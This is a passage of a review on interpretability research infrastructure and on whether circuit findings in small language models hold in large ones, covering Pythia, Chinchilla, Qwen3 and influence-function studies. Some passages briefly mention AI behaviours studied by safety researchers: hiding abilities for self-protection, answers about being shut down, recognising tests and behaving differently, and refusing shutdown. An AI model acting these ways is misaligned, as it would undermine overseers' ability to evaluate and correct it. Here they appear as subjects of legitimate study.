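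Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer the same kind of access to closed models, arguing that their system can keep the weights secret. The original design blocks direct access to the weights and permits only approved operations. But users who can save enough activations could calculate the weights from them, so a company would also have to limit what the server returns, perhaps to attribution scores. Isolating users' code is another problem. NDIF's server software can run untrusted code in a separate process, but according to its documentation, this is not a security boundary. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code they like and gives each of them a separate copy of the model, which prevents interference between users but takes far more hardware.

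Public money pays for most of NDIF. The US National Science Foundation supports the project with a grant and also funds Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer that provides NDIF's computing capacity. If the funding ended, researchers would keep their code and could still download the weights, but many would have nowhere to run the largest models.

The server software is open source, so other institutions can set up their own service. Heithoff and colleagues did so at a university in Ansbach, Germany. They received 29 applications for their trial and accepted 16, partly based on whether the hardware could run the proposed experiments. Their eight GPUs had 384 GB of memory in total, less than half of what Llama 3.1 405B needs at 16 bits. They also tried NDIF on another university's cluster, which had eight AMD processors with 192 GB each. The model code needed only small changes, but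 the cluster's fixed time limit on each job was a poor fit for a shared service, which has to keep its models loaded between requests.

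## Whether findings on small models hold for large ones

In a survey, the NDIF team found that most interpretability papers use small models. If large models work the same way as small ones, a researcher can study GPT-2 on a single GPU and lose little. If they don't, hardware limits have biased what the field knows, because its best-tested results describe models that few people use.

A method can work on a large model even when a finding from a small one doesn't hold there. Activation patching might correctly identify the important heads in a 70-billion-parameter model and reveal a mechanism that no small model has. It is also hard to define what counts as the same finding. Head 6 in layer 4 of one model has no obvious counterpart in a model with more layers and heads, so researchers can't match components by position. Trott asks when two models have the "same circuit" in *Generalizability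 in LLM-ology, revisited*. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways mechanisms could correspond. One is timing, since developmental milestones during training were highly correlated across the models studied.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They also measured the performance of the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models, but did not search them for circuits because that would have taken too much compute.

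They used four simple tasks: the names task, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that matched a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For each task they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

On the names task, where "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary", the circuit has three steps:

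1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps Pythia-160M uses to do a task, then measured how much each step relied on the expected attention heads in that model and in larger ones. Those heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of each step, and more than 70 per cent of the last one. Models of different sizes also learned the study's tasks after similar amounts of training text.

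The particular heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still completed the sentences correctly. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Some details of the algorithm also differed between models. Pythia-160M does not use duplicate-token heads, although larger Pythia models do. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

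This is good evidence that a circuit from a small model can be a useful guide to a larger one, at least for simple tasks. But the measurements tested for a known algorithm, so with a share of 50 or 70 per cent, larger models may also be doing something else. All the models except the smallest became about equally good at these tasks. Tigges and colleagues thought that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might well give different results. The Pythia models also share their training data and design.

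Researchers found features or neurons for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B when the models were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This is some evidence that findings carry over between model families, but the later results are weaker evidence because researchers already knew what to look for.

### Differences between families and between training runs

Size may matter less than other differences between models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) switched off attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80 per cent of a model's performance. The experiments covered the names task, copying repeated random tokens, and recalling facts that all models in a family got right.

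| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 (the paper gives both) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. Venkatesh attributes it to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several heads share one set of keys and values, so switching off one set disables the whole group. Most large models now use this design or something similar, so Venkatesh suggests they may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

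The experiment can't establish the cause, because the two families also differ in training data and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for names and for facts was in the first layer, and the counts may be low because switching it off damages the processing of any text. The control experiment does not rule this out, because it switched off a random head in a middle layer. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the most important heads were in later layers, so their location changed with size even within one family.

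Two models of the same size can also differ. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads, and notes that researchers had not systematically measured how similar such models are. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the difference between a small model and a large one is due to size. A conference abstract, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes one attempt to measure this variation. The team trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, changing the random starting values, data order or data selection. The versions made different predictions but became more alike as training went on.

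The smallest models can be especially misleading about larger ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same analysis on five Pythia models. The four with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters got at least 92.9 per cent of answers right, while the 70-million-parameter model got between 30 and 67 per cent right and differed from the others on several measures of its circuits.

If circuits carry over, a small model's circuit could save some of the work of finding the corresponding circuit in a large model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) trains a mapping from the importance scores in a small model to the components of a larger one. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits found by direct attribution on the larger model. The method worked best from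 Llama 3 1B to 3B and less well across larger gaps in model size, which limits its practical value because attribution patching on a 3-billion-parameter model already takes very little compute.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether the usual circuit analysis methods work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. To answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the model has to work out which answer is correct and then find its letter. The team studied only the second step. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The small versions also failed when they only had to pick the option that matched a given word, so lack of knowledge was not the only problem.

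The team began with a shortcut that needs no backward pass. The residual stream is a sum, so a single forward pass is enough to measure how much each attention head and MLP block adds directly to each letter's score. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. The team then used activation patching on only these 45, and patching them all together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics. Because the shortcut can miss components that act only through others, the team also searched backwards from the most interesting heads.

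Information about the correct answer appears to reach the output in two main steps. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. Other heads have less clear roles, and some always favour a particular letter.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain how the correct letter heads recognize the right label. A head compares a query from the end of the prompt with a key at each label. Each query and key has 128 numbers, but the team could compress their variation to three dimensions without reducing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

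- Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore seem to encode both general list position and something specific to the letters A to D. The team located the mechanism but could only partly explain it, and could not reliably predict its behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

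*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* is strong evidence that circuit analysis methods carry over to a large model. In an informal summary, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, although the infrastructure was a "massive" pain. The study provides no evidence that findings carry over, because the smaller versions of the model could not do the task and had no working circuit to compare. The researchers left open whether other models use the same algorithm.

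### A planning mechanism that develops with size

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs to look for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. By their definition, a model plans if an internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit.

In one task, the five models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", because "accountant" comes after it. All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an", and only the largest chose it in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct.

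In the largest model, features for "accountant" strengthened features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off these planning features, the model chose "an" less often. When they made the features five times as strong in sentences the model had got wrong, it chose "an" much more often. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any active.

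On a similar task about counting dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could find the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". An inability to work out the later word therefore doesn't fully explain why the smaller models failed.

The two smallest models showed little sign of this mechanism, but the 4-billion-parameter model had an early form of it, even though that model often gave the wrong answer. A model slightly too small for a task may therefore be a much better substitute for a large model than a very small one would be.

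Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, it picks a rhyming word in advance and writes a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones did not shape the line to fit it. Size is only one possible reason for the difference, because the models also differ in training and the two teams used different transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so they tested only its answers.

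### Influential training examples at different sizes

Grosse and colleagues found clear differences between models of different sizes when they used influence functions to trace the same answers back to training data. The table shows some of the highly influential training sequences they published for their smallest and largest models.

| Answer to be traced | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
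|---|---|---|
| An AI rejects a deal to trade safety for helpfulness | A passage about parody that contains "race to the bottom", a phrase from the answer | Advice on designing the goals of AI agents |
| A plan for making paperclips, written as a superintelligent agent | The word "paper" over and over | An article on AI systems that might hide their abilities to protect themselves |
| A sum about selling hair clips | A legal document about clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
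| A search program with meaningless variable names | Repetitions of the letters A, B and C | A similar search program in another language |

The influential text mostly shared words with the question or answer in the smallest model, and shared the subject or type of reasoning in the largest. Grosse and colleagues didn't always print the top-ranked sequence, so the contrast looks somewhat neater in the table than it was, but the longer lists followed the same pattern. For a joke answer about Canadian politics, the top 50 sequences for the smallest model all contained keywords from the answer, such as the band name Nickelback, while the top 50 for the largest contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

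Influence across languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the most influence on an answer about being shut down, then translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence increased steadily in the larger models.

Some patterns appeared at every model size. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the answer. For famous quotations, the most influential sequences in every model contained nearly identical passages. The effect of word order also appeared at all sizes.

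Part of the difference may arise because the larger assistant wrote many of the answers, and the smallest model might never have produced such answers itself. Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized assistant, because the patterns varied so much with model size. A group with only enough compute to study the smallest model might have concluded that language models learn mainly from matching words.

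Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, were more encouraging about small models. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten selections of training data and measured their losses on six test datasets. A selection that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally lowered the loss of the largest one too, although the small model used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The 40-million-parameter models were also good predictors on four of the six datasets, but were less reliable on the question-answering datasets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

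They also tested attribution to individual training examples, but only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used scores from small models to predict how changes in the training data would affect the largest model. Using a model 1,000 times smaller reduced the linear datamodelling score, which measures how well such predictions match the actual effects, only from 0.21 to 0.19. The small model was therefore nearly as good as the large one, but both scores are low.

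The two studies are compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues mostly measured the effect of whole datasets on average performance, while Grosse and colleagues looked for the individual passages behind particular answers. Khaddaj and colleagues' largest language model was also smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. A small model may therefore be good enough for choosing training data but unreliable for explaining where a large model's answer came from.

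### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Most of these comparisons use dense models, whereas the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares the two types on superposition, the overlap between the directions of features. Mixture-of-experts models had less superposition than dense models with the same number of active and total parameters. As features became rarer, dense models switched abruptly between ways of storing them, while mixture-of-experts models changed more gradually. Less overlap should make individual neurons easier to interpret, so difficulties found in dense models may be smaller in mixtures of experts.

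Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, which dense models lack. *RouterInterp* (2026) presents a method for interpreting the router's choices of expert, for use alongside existing methods for attention and MLP blocks. Researchers can't study routing in a small dense model, but they could study it in a small mixture-of-experts model.

There is less evidence on reasoning models. The circuit comparisons above concern the next few words after short prompts, where a model does not reason in writing. Even a method that carries over may need adjusting for a reasoning model, as Goodfire found when it steered DeepSeek R1.

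### Training a small model to show the behaviour

Small models don't show some of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to understand, such as recognizing a test and behaving differently because of it. Researchers can train a small model to show such a behaviour and study that model instead. This works best when the small model has the capacity for the behaviour but hasn't had enough training in it.

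Lieberum and colleagues suspected that small Chinchilla models failed at multiple-choice questions because such questions were rare in their training data, not because the task was inherently hard. They were probably right, since Mistral 7B scores far above chance on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, although it is no larger than the Chinchilla model that did no better than guessing. A researcher could now study the task on one GPU, but would still need to check whether Mistral uses the same kinds of attention heads as the large Chinchilla model.

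A small model trained to give the right output may not use the same mechanism as a large one. A small model trained on enough sentences about occupations could learn that "an" follows "handles financial records is" without representing "accountant". Its answers would match those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but its attribution graph would show no planning. The problem is worse when researchers ask where a behavior came from. If they train a small model to refuse to be shut down, they already know the source of the refusal, and the result doesn't explain why a large model refuses without such training.

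Researchers can still use a trained small model to develop a hypothesis. Testing it on the large model may then take only a few passes, for example to patch the components expected to matter. If the large model's weights are open, a shared service can make this test affordable.
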